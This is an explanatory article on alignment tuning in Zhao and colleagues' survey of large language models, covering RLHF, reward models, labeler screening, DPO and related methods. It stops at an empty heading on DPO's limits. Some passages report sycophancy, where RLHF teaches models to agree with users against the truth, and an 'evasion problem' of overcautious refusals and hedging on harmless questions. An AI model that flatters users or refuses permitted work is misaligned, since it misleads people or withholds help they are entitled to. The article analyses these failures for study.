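# Alignment tuning and RLHF in "A Survey of Large Language Models" by Wayne Xin Zhao and colleagues

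## What is the survey, and what does it mean by alignment?

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), by Wayne Xin Zhao, Kun Zhou and colleagues, reviews how developers build, adapt, use and test large language models. These programs have billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. One part of the article covers alignment, which means making a model behave the way people want. The team, mostly based at Renmin University of China in Beijing, posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 31 March 2023 and has revised it many times since.

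Zhao came to the subject from nearby fields. An old staff page at Renmin University of China lists him as an associate professor from 2017, working on recommender systems, topic modelling and social media data. Before that he was at Peking University, according to the entry *Wayne Xin Zhao* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. His group also trains its own models, including YuLan-Mini, a language model designed to need less training data. Several of the survey's authors worked on it, and the ACL Anthology lists the 2025 paper under *Wayne Xin Zhao*.

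Zhao and colleagues explain in a closing note that they planned the survey at a group meeting, as a readable report for their own team. That origin still shows in the article, which is mostly a guide to techniques. It treats alignment much more as a step in building a model, with methods and practical tricks, than as a philosophical problem or a long-term danger.

### Where alignment comes in the making of a model

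The main body of the survey covers the stages of a model's development and use in order: pre-training in section 4, adaptation in section 5, use in section 6 and evaluation in section 7. "Alignment tuning" is section 5.2, between instruction tuning (5.1) and more efficient ways to adapt a model (5.3).

One prompt can illustrate what each stage does. The survey's example, from the training of OpenAI's InstructGPT, is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

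In pre-training, the model reads a large corpus and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training adjusts the parameters to raise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A model that has just finished this stage will respond to the career prompt by continuing the text in some likely way. It may produce five ideas, or it may produce "List five ideas for how to ask for a raise", because such lines often appear in lists on the web.

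Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which the survey treats as the same method as instruction tuning, fixes that problem. A person demonstrates a good answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and training raises $\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, the same kind of sum as before. After training on many thousands of these demonstrations, the model answers requests.

But a model can answer the career prompt in many ways. One list might suggest talking to the manager, taking a course and going on holiday, while another suggests quitting tomorrow and investing the savings in a friend's restaurant. Both lists are fluent and have five items. In alignment tuning, people compare answers like these, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on human judgements, scores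 the first model's answers, and the first model learns to produce answers that score well. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), don't use reinforcement learning.

The last two stages, instruction tuning and alignment tuning, overlap more than the table of contents suggests. Supervised fine-tuning appears again in section 5.2 as the first step of RLHF, and a subsection there covers alignment by fine-tuning on carefully chosen examples. Alignment tuning therefore differs from instruction tuning in its purpose and in the standards people use to choose the data, not in the algorithm.

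### Why word prediction is not enough

Zhao and colleagues say alignment is needed because language models sometimes fabricate information, pursue inaccurate objectives, or produce harmful, misleading and biased text. They attribute this to pre-training, which teaches models to predict words without taking human values or preferences into account. The first formula above supports this explanation, since its terms measure only how probable the next token is, not whether the text is true or kind. Tokens from a page of confident nonsense in the corpus therefore count as much as tokens from a textbook.

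The survey gives no measurements at this point, but a paper it draws on does. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tested models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 prompts, half of them labelled toxic, had the models continue them and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. Without any intervention, toxicity rose steadily with model size. Larger models are better at predicting words, so on this measure, getting better at the pre-training task made the models behave worse.

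The same experiment complicates the story, though. Askell and colleagues also put a long text in front of each input: fourteen invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, with an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. This reduced toxicity with no further training, and on the toxic prompts it helped larger models more. A pre-trained model can apparently already produce much of the wanted behaviour. Pre-training just gives it no general tendency to favour that behaviour over the rest of what it has read. (Toxicity detectors are crude instruments, and the paper warns of biased labels and of low agreement among the people who supply them.)

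"Pursuing inaccurate objectives" is harder to explain this way, and section 5.2.1 gives no example of it. Fabrication and abuse follow fairly directly from imitating the web, but it isn't obvious what wrong objective a word predictor would have. The phrase might suggest inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained model pursues the goal it was trained on. However, the authors mention that only in passing and describe it as essentially similar to the criteria they discuss.

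The survey's working definition of alignment is making models "act in line with human expectations", but it doesn't specify which humans. Askell and colleagues are more careful in an appendix, where they describe alignment as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes the same way. They then list questions this leaves open, including whose ranking should count and how to combine the rankings of people who disagree. Zhao and colleagues don't take up these questions in their account of the criteria, where they name helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the three standards for a model's behaviour.

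### The three criteria

The definitions in section 5.2.1 closely paraphrase those of Askell and colleagues, who introduced theirs as "very brief notes", but the differences in wording matter.

A helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task, concisely and efficiently, and asks for more information when it needs it. With the career prompt, it might first ask whether the user is bored or exhausted, since the advice would differ. Zhao and colleagues consider helpfulness difficult to achieve because the user's intention is hard to define precisely and hard to measure. Somebody who asks for five ideas may want permission to quit. The survey leaves out a related requirement from Askell and colleagues, that the assistant should ideally redirect an ill-informed request, such as one for help building a website in assembly language, a notation very close to the machine's own instructions.

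An honest model gives accurate content and doesn't make things up. It also conveys how uncertain it is, which is harder because it has to know the limits of its own knowledge, or in the survey's phrase, "know unknowns". The survey leaves out two points from the original. One is calibration, a concrete standard by which a model that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The other is a warning that it isn't enough for a model to imitate what a humble and honest expert would say. The warning matters because supervised fine-tuning is imitation, and a model trained on answers that begin "I'm not certain, but" can learn the phrase without learning when it applies.

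Harmlessness means that the model should not be offensive or discriminatory, should detect disguised attempts to use it for malicious ends, and should politely refuse to take part in something dangerous. The survey finds this difficult to define because people and societies disagree about what counts as harmful and how bad it is. The answer also depends on who is using the model, what they ask and when, so a fixed list of forbidden topics will be wrong in some cases.

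Zhao and colleagues conclude that the criteria are "quite subjective" and hard to turn directly into something a computer can optimise. This is why developers use human feedback. Even if nobody can write down a formula for "helpful", a developer can ask people which of two answers is more helpful. Zhao and colleagues also recommend red teaming, which mostly serves harmlessness. Testers deliberately provoke harmful outputs, and developers then update the model to prevent them.

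### Is honesty more objective than the other two?

"A Survey of Large Language Models" describes alignment criteria as generally subjective, with honesty as the exception. Citing Askell and colleagues, it states that honesty is more objective than helpfulness and harmlessness, so training for it could rely less on human effort.

The citation is accurate. Askell and colleagues write that honesty is more objective than the other two criteria, so more of the training for it may be possible without human input. They suggest training for calibration on factual claims and letting the model use search. But they make this point in a bullet in their introduction and don't test it. A few lines later they add that all three criteria are "at least somewhat subjective", and the survey makes much the same general remark.

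Their experiments give the claim little support. The researchers wrote about fifty test comparisons for each criterion, in which a model had to pick the better of two responses. The models scored best on honesty, which the researchers found "a bit ironic" because the same models fabricated information when people talked to them. A footnote explains that the honesty tests measured a mixture that included accuracy and a preference for humble phrasing. The tests didn't account for what information the model itself had, which honesty depends on. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, it may have no better information, or it may contain the right date and give the wrong one anyway. The output is the same in both cases, but only the second looks like dishonesty.

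In another footnote, Askell and colleagues point out that honesty includes both stating only true things and not causing false beliefs, and that these can conflict, because a list of true facts can mislead. They propose choosing whichever kind of honesty is most helpful and harmless in such cases, which makes honesty, the supposedly objective criterion, depend on the two subjective ones.

The narrower claim that *accuracy* is easier to check than helpfulness or harm does seem right. The survey comes close to this when it mentions that developers can replace honesty with correctness, as DeepMind did for its chatbot Sparrow. Anthropic's next paper took a similar view of the training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) doesn't explicitly target honesty, on the grounds that techniques other than pure human feedback may work better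 for it. This was again a belief about future methods. The models in that paper did improve on honesty tests after training with human feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness.

### When the criteria conflict

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. To be helpful in the survey's sense, the model should answer clearly and efficiently, starting with bleach and ammonia. To be harmless in the survey's sense, it should watch for disguised malicious requests and refuse to assist in anything dangerous. The same question could come from a worried parent or a poisoner. Refusing would fail the parent, who is the far more common user and might be hurt for lack of the answer, while answering would give the poisoner a little help, though no more than the warning on the bottle does.

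Most people would want the model to answer, perhaps with a safety warning, and to become more cautious if the user then asked about quantities and closed rooms. The survey's three definitions don't lead to that result. The original at least set a priority by saying that the assistant should attempt the task "as long as this isn't harmful". The survey drops this condition from its definition of helpfulness, which therefore conflicts with its definition of harmlessness. Even with the condition restored, someone would have to decide how much risk counts as harm.

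Askell and colleagues distinguish conflicts between different people's interests from milder conflicts within one person's interests. An honest answer may hurt the feelings of the person who asked, but in principle there is a best answer for that person. When someone asks for help building a bomb to use against others, no assistant can be fully aligned with everyone involved. A developer who trains a model to refuse puts the potential victims' interests first, rightly in that case. The survey returns to the matter only as an engineering problem. It suggests training separate reward models for different criteria and combining their scores, which leaves the choice between competing interests to whoever sets the weights.

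Askell and colleagues also considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", meaning that the assistant always responds to human feedback and carries out instructions as people intended them. They left it off their list, and the survey's criteria don't include it either. They cautioned that they hadn't chosen the three criteria with security in mind, and that an AI system that isn't fully aligned needs further safeguards.

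### Which version says what

The arXiv text includes a revision log that helps date the alignment section. On 10 September 2023, the authors added the practical advice on RLHF, the subsection on alignment without RLHF, and the comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. They added process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of an answer, on 23 November 2023. The last logged revision of section 5 was on 25 September 2024. The three criteria don't appear in the log, so their definitions probably date from the first version.

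The eighteenth version is labelled a "major update on March 7, 2026", but its alignment material may not be current. The log has no entry for that date, and its only 2026 entry, from 27 February, concerns new models in a figure. The closing chapter still describes GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, as "the most recent".

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) substantially revised *A Survey of Large Language Models* to give a current account, published under the same title in the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science*. The journal received the manuscript on 14 February 2026, accepted it on 17 March and published it open access as article 2012627 in volume 20, issue 12.

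This version renames "adaptation" to "post-training", now the usual name for all training after pre-training, and no longer gives alignment its own section. The new section 4 covers supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, where RLHF is one of two featured methods. The other uses verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking the model's answer against a known result or a test, mostly in mathematics and coding. Zhao and colleagues describe this as "a shift from human-value alignment toward capability enhancement". It also partly supports the earlier remark about honesty, since the part of honesty that a machine can check proved trainable without human judges, although learning to solve equations correctly does not in itself teach a model to admit when it can't.

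The journal version keeps the three criteria but covers them in much less detail. They appear first as what human judges assess in RLHF, and then as the "3H criteria", attributed to "prior alignment research". Section 4 no longer defines them or discusses what makes each one difficult. The evaluation chapter names a few tests for them, including TruthfulQA for helpfulness and honesty. Askell and colleagues had already found that putting some TruthfulQA examples in the prompt raised scores on it significantly, and they doubted that the test posed a difficult alignment problem on its own. The new priorities are clear in the journal version's typical recipe for fine-tuning data, in which mathematics and coding each make up 20 to 30%, while safety shares "a minor proportion" with examples that teach the model its own identity.

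## How does the survey say human feedback is collected and used in RLHF?

RLHF starts with people, usually called labelers, who read a model's answers and judge them. Zhao and colleagues recommend choosing labelers with a good education and excellent English. They report that for Sparrow, for example, DeepMind required native English speakers based in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree.

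Even well-qualified labelers may judge answers differently from the researchers who hired them. According to the survey, OpenAI's researchers chose labelers for InstructGPT by labelling a small sample themselves and keeping the candidates who agreed with them most. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a broader test with four criteria. Two measured agreement with the researchers, on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers. The researchers also graded the candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech about. The researchers used soft cutoffs (75% agreement, 6 out of 7 for the written answers), but made the final choice subjectively.

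DeepMind's GopherCite is a model that answers questions and supports each answer with a quotation, usually from a web page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes its pool of "super raters", contractors who matched the researchers' preferences on 85% of a test set. Zhao and colleagues say that such raters get priority in later work. DeepMind went further and had them supply all of GopherCite's training data.

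### Whose values do the labelers represent?

This screening makes the researchers' own judgement the standard. Zhao and colleagues treat a mismatch between researchers and labelers as a cause of low-quality feedback. In their section on labelers, they don't discuss whose values the chosen people represent, or connect their earlier point about disagreement over harm to a hiring rule that favours British graduates.

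The InstructGPT paper is much more direct, with a section called "Who are we aligning to?" Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a questionnaire, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled unclear cases in a shared chat room, so their preferences also shaped the data. The preferences of OpenAI's customers did too, because they sent most of the prompts for the later stages. The company had admitted these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to a specific group for a specific application, and that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

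They also tested whether the result depended on those 40 labelers. A second group, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. This suggests the model hadn't just learned the particular preferences of its trainers. The unscreened group also agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened one (77% against 73%), so screening didn't obviously make labelers more consistent. But both groups came from the same two vendors, so the test doesn't show what people who never do this kind of work would prefer.

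### Rankings, questions and rules

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three ways of collecting feedback. In the ranking-based approach, labelers compare several answers to one prompt. Early projects asked only for the best answer, which ignores differences among the rest. The survey presents the Elo rating system used in chess as the solution, citing Sparrow.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) explains that Sparrow's raters still only picked the best of several responses, so the survey's account isn't quite right. The reward model then learns from those choices to predict an Elo score. InstructGPT is a better example of full ranking, since its labelers ordered four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

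In the question-based approach, labelers answer set questions about the output. The survey's example is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web. Its labelers said whether the retrieved documents were useful for answering the question. Menick and colleagues also asked GopherCite's raters whether an answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, since an answer can be plausible even when its quotation doesn't support it.

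In the rule-based approach, raters judge whether the model broke a particular rule. Sparrow had 23 rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening". A rater saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then reported whether it had. Glaese and colleagues found that specific rules made judgements more consistent, though agreement was still not high. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, raters scored 0.53 when asked about specific harms and 0.37 when asked about harm in general.

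Specific rules also don't cover every harm. Uncovered harms appeared in at least 19 of 566 conversations that probed for harm in general. To protect the raters, the researchers collected less data on rules about the most upsetting content, and Sparrow followed those rules less well. Some harms appear only across many answers. For example, a chatbot can obey a rule against stereotypes and still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists. On one test of stereotyping, reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10.

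Zhao and colleagues add that OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to classify whether answers broke human-written rules. People still write the rules but no longer judge each answer, so this method is close to the AI feedback that the survey treats as an alternative to human feedback.

### The three steps

For RLHF itself, the survey follows InstructGPT's three steps. It describes them in prose, so the formulas here come from Ouyang and colleagues, as do these dataset sizes:

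| Step | Training prompts | Source of prompts | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | mostly labelers | example answers |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | mostly customers | rankings of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | customers only | nothing |

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a reasonable starting point, although the survey notes that developers sometimes skip it.

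The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Nobody tells it what the scores should be. It only learns from pairs in which a labeler preferred one answer, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$. The difference between the two scores gives a predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$:

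$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, averaged over all pairs. Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the sensible list of career ideas and 0.2 to the one that recommends investing in a friend's restaurant. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the sensible list is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler did prefer it and 1.31 if the labeler chose the other list. In the second case, training raises the restaurant list's score relative to the sensible list's.

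Only differences matter in this formula. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. (OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged zero.)

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. The reward also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model that training started from:

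$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the starting model. InstructGPT used a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.02. If an answer scores 2.0 and the logarithm of the ratio is 15, the reward is $2.0 - 0.02 \times 15 = 1.7$. A log-ratio of 15 means that the model in training is about 3.3 million times as likely as the starting model to write this exact answer. An average increase of 16% in each token's probability is enough to produce this ratio over a 100-token answer.

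The penalty is used because the reward model is imperfect. It was trained on a limited set of answers, and a language model that strays far from them may produce strange text that scores well but that no person would like. The full InstructGPT objective also includes a term for ordinary text prediction, which preserves the language model's general abilities.

The PPO algorithm then adjusts the language model. A separate value model estimates the expected reward, and PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer earns more than that and less likely if it earns less. PPO also keeps each update small. With InstructGPT's settings, moving a token's probability more than about 20% in the favoured direction brings no further gain. Zhao and colleagues list Sparrow among the systems that use PPO, but Glaese and colleagues trained it with advantage actor-critic, an algorithm that has no such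 limit.

### Did it work?

RLHF worked very well on its own terms. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the same-sized model it was built from, in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had some good examples in its prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

That last, famous result shows the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, because the comparison was with a model that had never been trained to follow instructions. Comparing InstructGPT with a model that had only the supervised step is a better measure of what RLHF adds. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT won about 73% of those comparisons, so training on human preferences did help, though less than the first comparison suggests.

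While collecting training data, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluation they asked for truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers "really" cared about.

### Practical advice, and a problem with beam search

One of Zhao and colleagues' tips for making RLHF work is to use a reward model at least as large as the model being trained, because larger ones judge answers better. They cite LLaMA 2, a 2023 model from Meta, whose developers started the reward model from a version of the chat model so that both had the same knowledge. InstructGPT, by contrast, used a reward model of only 6 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues had found that a 175-billion-parameter one could predict preferences better but was less stable to train and needed much more computing power to use. Zhao and colleagues also warn that large reward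 models overfit, and suggest training them to predict the text of the preferred answers as well.

Sparrow offers some evidence for the survey's suggestion to use separate reward models. When Glaese and colleagues trained only for human preference, people liked the answers more, but the model broke more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced the violations, and people still preferred the answers to those of the original chatbot.

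The survey also recommends "best-of-N" fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and developers fine-tune the model on the chosen answers until it stops improving. This gives reinforcement learning a stronger and more stable starting point. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of LLaMA 2, improving the reward model along the way. Collecting new preferences between rounds lets labelers respond to the current model's mistakes, and mixing in samples from earlier rounds helps keep the model from losing abilities.

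The advice on beam search is less sound. RLHF needs several candidate answers per prompt, and Zhao and colleagues suggest generating them with beam search instead of repeated sampling, saying that it takes one pass and makes the candidates more diverse. Ordinary beam search tends to make them less diverse, because at each step it keeps the few most probable partial answers, which are often nearly identical. For the career prompt, it could easily return five lists that differ only in the wording of the last item, such as "take a holiday" or "take a break".

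The confusion comes from the survey's footnote, which links to *group* beam search. This variant splits the candidates into groups and penalises a group for repeating the choices of the others. The claim about diversity is reasonable for that method, but not for beam search in general. The efficiency gain is also doubtful, because beam search must extend every candidate at every step, and a computer can sample several answers in parallel.

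A deeper problem is that PPO assumes the answers are random samples from the model in training. Beam search picks out unusually probable answers, so PPO's updates would no longer estimate the right quantity. InstructGPT's developers used plain random sampling at this stage. That is the better choice for anyone following the survey, and group beam search is better kept for cases where they only need a varied set of answers to rank.

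### Feedback on each step

Process supervision scores each step of an answer, rather than giving the whole answer one score as in the methods described so far. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. Scoring only the result would reward this invalid method because 1/4 is correct, but scoring each step can catch the error.

The survey's main example of feedback on individual steps is PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems, with each step labelled positive, negative or neutral. Developers use such data to train a process reward model. They can use this model to search for good solutions and fine-tune the language model on them, or to choose among finished answers. Labelling every step by hand is expensive, so some researchers have other language models do it, or use an automated search to estimate whether a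 step is correct.

Process supervision suits mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong. It's much less clear what the steps of good career advice would be, or who could label them. The method is therefore mostly useful for improving reasoning, and the survey doesn't explain how it would help with the more contested parts of helpfulness or harmlessness.

### The weaknesses the survey admits

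The survey acknowledges that labelers disagree about which answer is best. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one labeler because of cost, so the data don't show where opinion was divided. Ouyang and colleagues add that the average preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group.

The survey looks at alternatives such as DPO mainly because RLHF needs a lot of memory and is unstable. RLHF keeps the model in training, the reward model and a copy of the starting model in memory together, and PPO is sensitive to its settings. Glaese and colleagues had to run five models at once, so they had the models share most of their layers. Computing time is less of a problem, since training the largest InstructGPT took under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

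Zhao and colleagues also say that models trained with typical RLHF tend to be harmless but less helpful, which they call the "evasion problem". For example, a chatbot that always replies "I can't answer that" never breaks a rule against harm. But evasiveness depends heavily on what labelers reward. In the survey's main example, InstructGPT, labelers put helpfulness first during training, and the model usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

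InstructGPT could still give evasive answers to harmless questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, so the labelers favoured hedged answers and the reward model learned the same preference.

The most serious weakness is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The survey discusses it only in section 9.7, on hallucination, where Zhao and colleagues recommend RLHF as a way to reduce false statements, then mention that human preference data can teach models to please people at the expense of truth.

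A later paper, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), proves that RLHF increases sycophancy if answers endorsing a user's false belief are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. When training is weak, it is enough for endorsements to score higher on average than corrections. The paper argues that such a gap comes from human labelers who favour agreement. The reward model learns this preference, and optimisation then magnifies it.

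A small difference in reward can greatly change how often a model gives an answer. With the reward formula above, training ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the total to 1. If the starting model endorses a false claim 30% of the time, every endorsement scores exactly 0.1 more than every correction, and $\beta = 0.02$, then the odds of endorsement rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and the endorsement rate rises to 98%. This isn't a forecast for any real model, because real scores vary much more and actual training may stop far short of this limit. Best-of-N selection, which the survey recommends as preparation, has a similar effect. If endorsements always score higher, choosing the best of eight answers raises the rate from 30% to 94%.

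Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. An important exception in the theory is a model that almost always corrects the false claim to begin with. It has few endorsements to amplify, so the effect nearly disappears.

One remedy the survey mentions is combining the preferences of several people. This should reduce individual mistakes, but it won't remove a bias toward agreement that most labelers share. Shapira and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse. Any sycophancy the model had before RLHF would remain.

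## What alternatives to RLHF does the survey describe, and how does it compare them?

In Section 5.2.4 of the survey, "Alignment without RLHF", Zhao and colleagues first criticize RLHF for being unstable and needing a lot of memory. They write that developers must train the language model, the reward model and the reference model (the copy of the language model used to compute the KL penalty) at the same time, but the reward and reference models normally stay fixed during reinforcement learning and only take up memory. They also omit PPO's value model, which does train alongside the language model. Their complaint about memory is still fair, because each extra model with 7 billion parameters takes another 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

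The alternatives skip reinforcement learning and fine-tune the model directly on examples of good behaviour. Developers must choose where the examples come from and which loss to train with.

### Finding good answers

One easy source of training data is an existing reward model. In RAFT, developers fine-tune the language model on whichever of its own answers the reward model ranks highest. This is much the same as the best-of-N selection that the survey recommends as preparation for PPO, but RAFT uses it in place of PPO.

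RAFT removes RLHF's unstable reinforcement learning step, but people still have to compare answers to train the reward model, which is expensive. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an existing reward model may miss the faults of a model trained separately. The reward model's own faults also affect training. If it scores flattery highly, RAFT will fill the training set with flattering answers.

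Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, relies on written principles instead. The model criticises its own harmful answer against a principle and rewrites it, several times if necessary, and developers then fine-tune on the revised answers. For example, if a user asks how to secretly read a partner's messages, the model might first explain how, then criticise that answer for breaching the partner's privacy, and finally rewrite it to decline and suggest talking to the partner.

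The survey classifies this as a method without RLHF, but its RLHF section describes another use of the principles, in which a language model compares pairs of answers in place of human labelers. This method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), still uses reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues conflate the two in the journal version, where they apply the name RLAIF to the self-criticism and say that "AI-generated guidelines" serve as the reward. In their earlier account, people write the guidelines and the AI applies them.

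AI feedback saves labelling work, and the survey also presents it as a remedy for models that are harmless but unhelpful. It makes the chosen values easier to inspect too, because a page of principles is much faster to read than tens of thousands of rankings. But somebody still has to choose the principles, and the model can only apply them as well as it can interpret them, so it won't criticise an insult it fails to detect.

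Stable Alignment gets feedback from a simulated society of language models. One model answers an instruction, neighbouring models rate the answer and suggest changes, and the first model revises it. Zhao and colleagues compare this to how people learn social norms from each other. The comparison is generous, because similar models may all make the same mistake, whereas people can also draw on experience from outside their group.

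The survey also describes FIGA, whose developers include three of the survey's own authors, Tianyi Tang, Wayne Xin Zhao and Ji-Rong Wen. FIGA starts with a poor answer and a version that a language model has improved. Its loss encourages the desirable tokens, penalises the undesirable ones and ignores the trivial ones. If the only fault in a five-line career list is the advice to invest in a friend's restaurant, the model can learn from that line without treating the other four as bad. The survey's conclusion cites FIGA alongside DPO as an example of simplified alignment, although the journal version's post-training section doesn't name FIGA.

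### How DPO works

DPO learns from the same data as a reward model, with each example pairing a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to a prompt $x$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these pairs can train the language model directly.

They begin with what RLHF tries to achieve in its last step, which is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

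$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the average reward minus the average KL penalty, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training can't change the first part, and the second is at its best, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the model that RLHF is looking for.

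Knowing the formula doesn't immediately help, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula can be turned round to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward model's preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. Let $h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of an answer, which measures how far the model in training has moved toward or away from it. Putting this model in place of $\pi^*$ then gives the DPO loss:

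$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big).$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the sensible career list by 2 and lowered that of the restaurant list by 3. The sensible list is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the restaurant list is about a twentieth as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, so the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the loss was 0.69.

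Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. DPO needs no separate reward model or value model, and the language model doesn't have to generate answers during training.

### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF?

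Zhao and colleagues say that optimising the DPO loss is equivalent to optimising the rewards, and give no conditions. The journal version says DPO has the same optimal model "under standard assumptions", without listing them.

One assumption is that each answer has a score, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Real groups can violate this assumption. If most labelers prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit their preferences. RLHF's usual reward model makes the same assumption, so both methods go wrong in such cases.

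The comparison depends more on the other assumptions, which are that the reward model can express the true reward, the language model can express $\pi^*$, and both methods have unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when these assumptions fail. If the language model is too limited to express $\pi^*$ but the reward model is good enough, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases strictly better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it doesn't use a separate reward model to learn from the preferences. Shi and colleagues mention InstructGPT, whose reward model was much smaller than its language model, as a case where the two clearly differ in capacity. If both models are too limited, either method can do better.

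DPO can also be less accurate than RLHF when data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ out of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$, whereas a reward model trained to find the few relevant features can reach about $k \log d / n$. If 5 of 1,000 features matter, these errors are roughly $1{,}000/n$ and $35/n$, ignoring constants. The task was designed to show this gap, so the result doesn't show how large the gap usually is, but it is a good reason to doubt the journal version's description of DPO and related methods as "data-efficient".

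The journal version makes a second equivalence claim that is harder to defend, that DPO is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning with an implicit reward of 1 for preferred answers and 0 for the others, plus a KL penalty. With those fixed rewards, the best model would have a margin of exactly 1 between the two answers. DPO's loss at that margin is 0.31 and keeps falling as the margin grows, so if labelers always prefer the same answer, training pushes the margin past 1.

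### The limits of DPO

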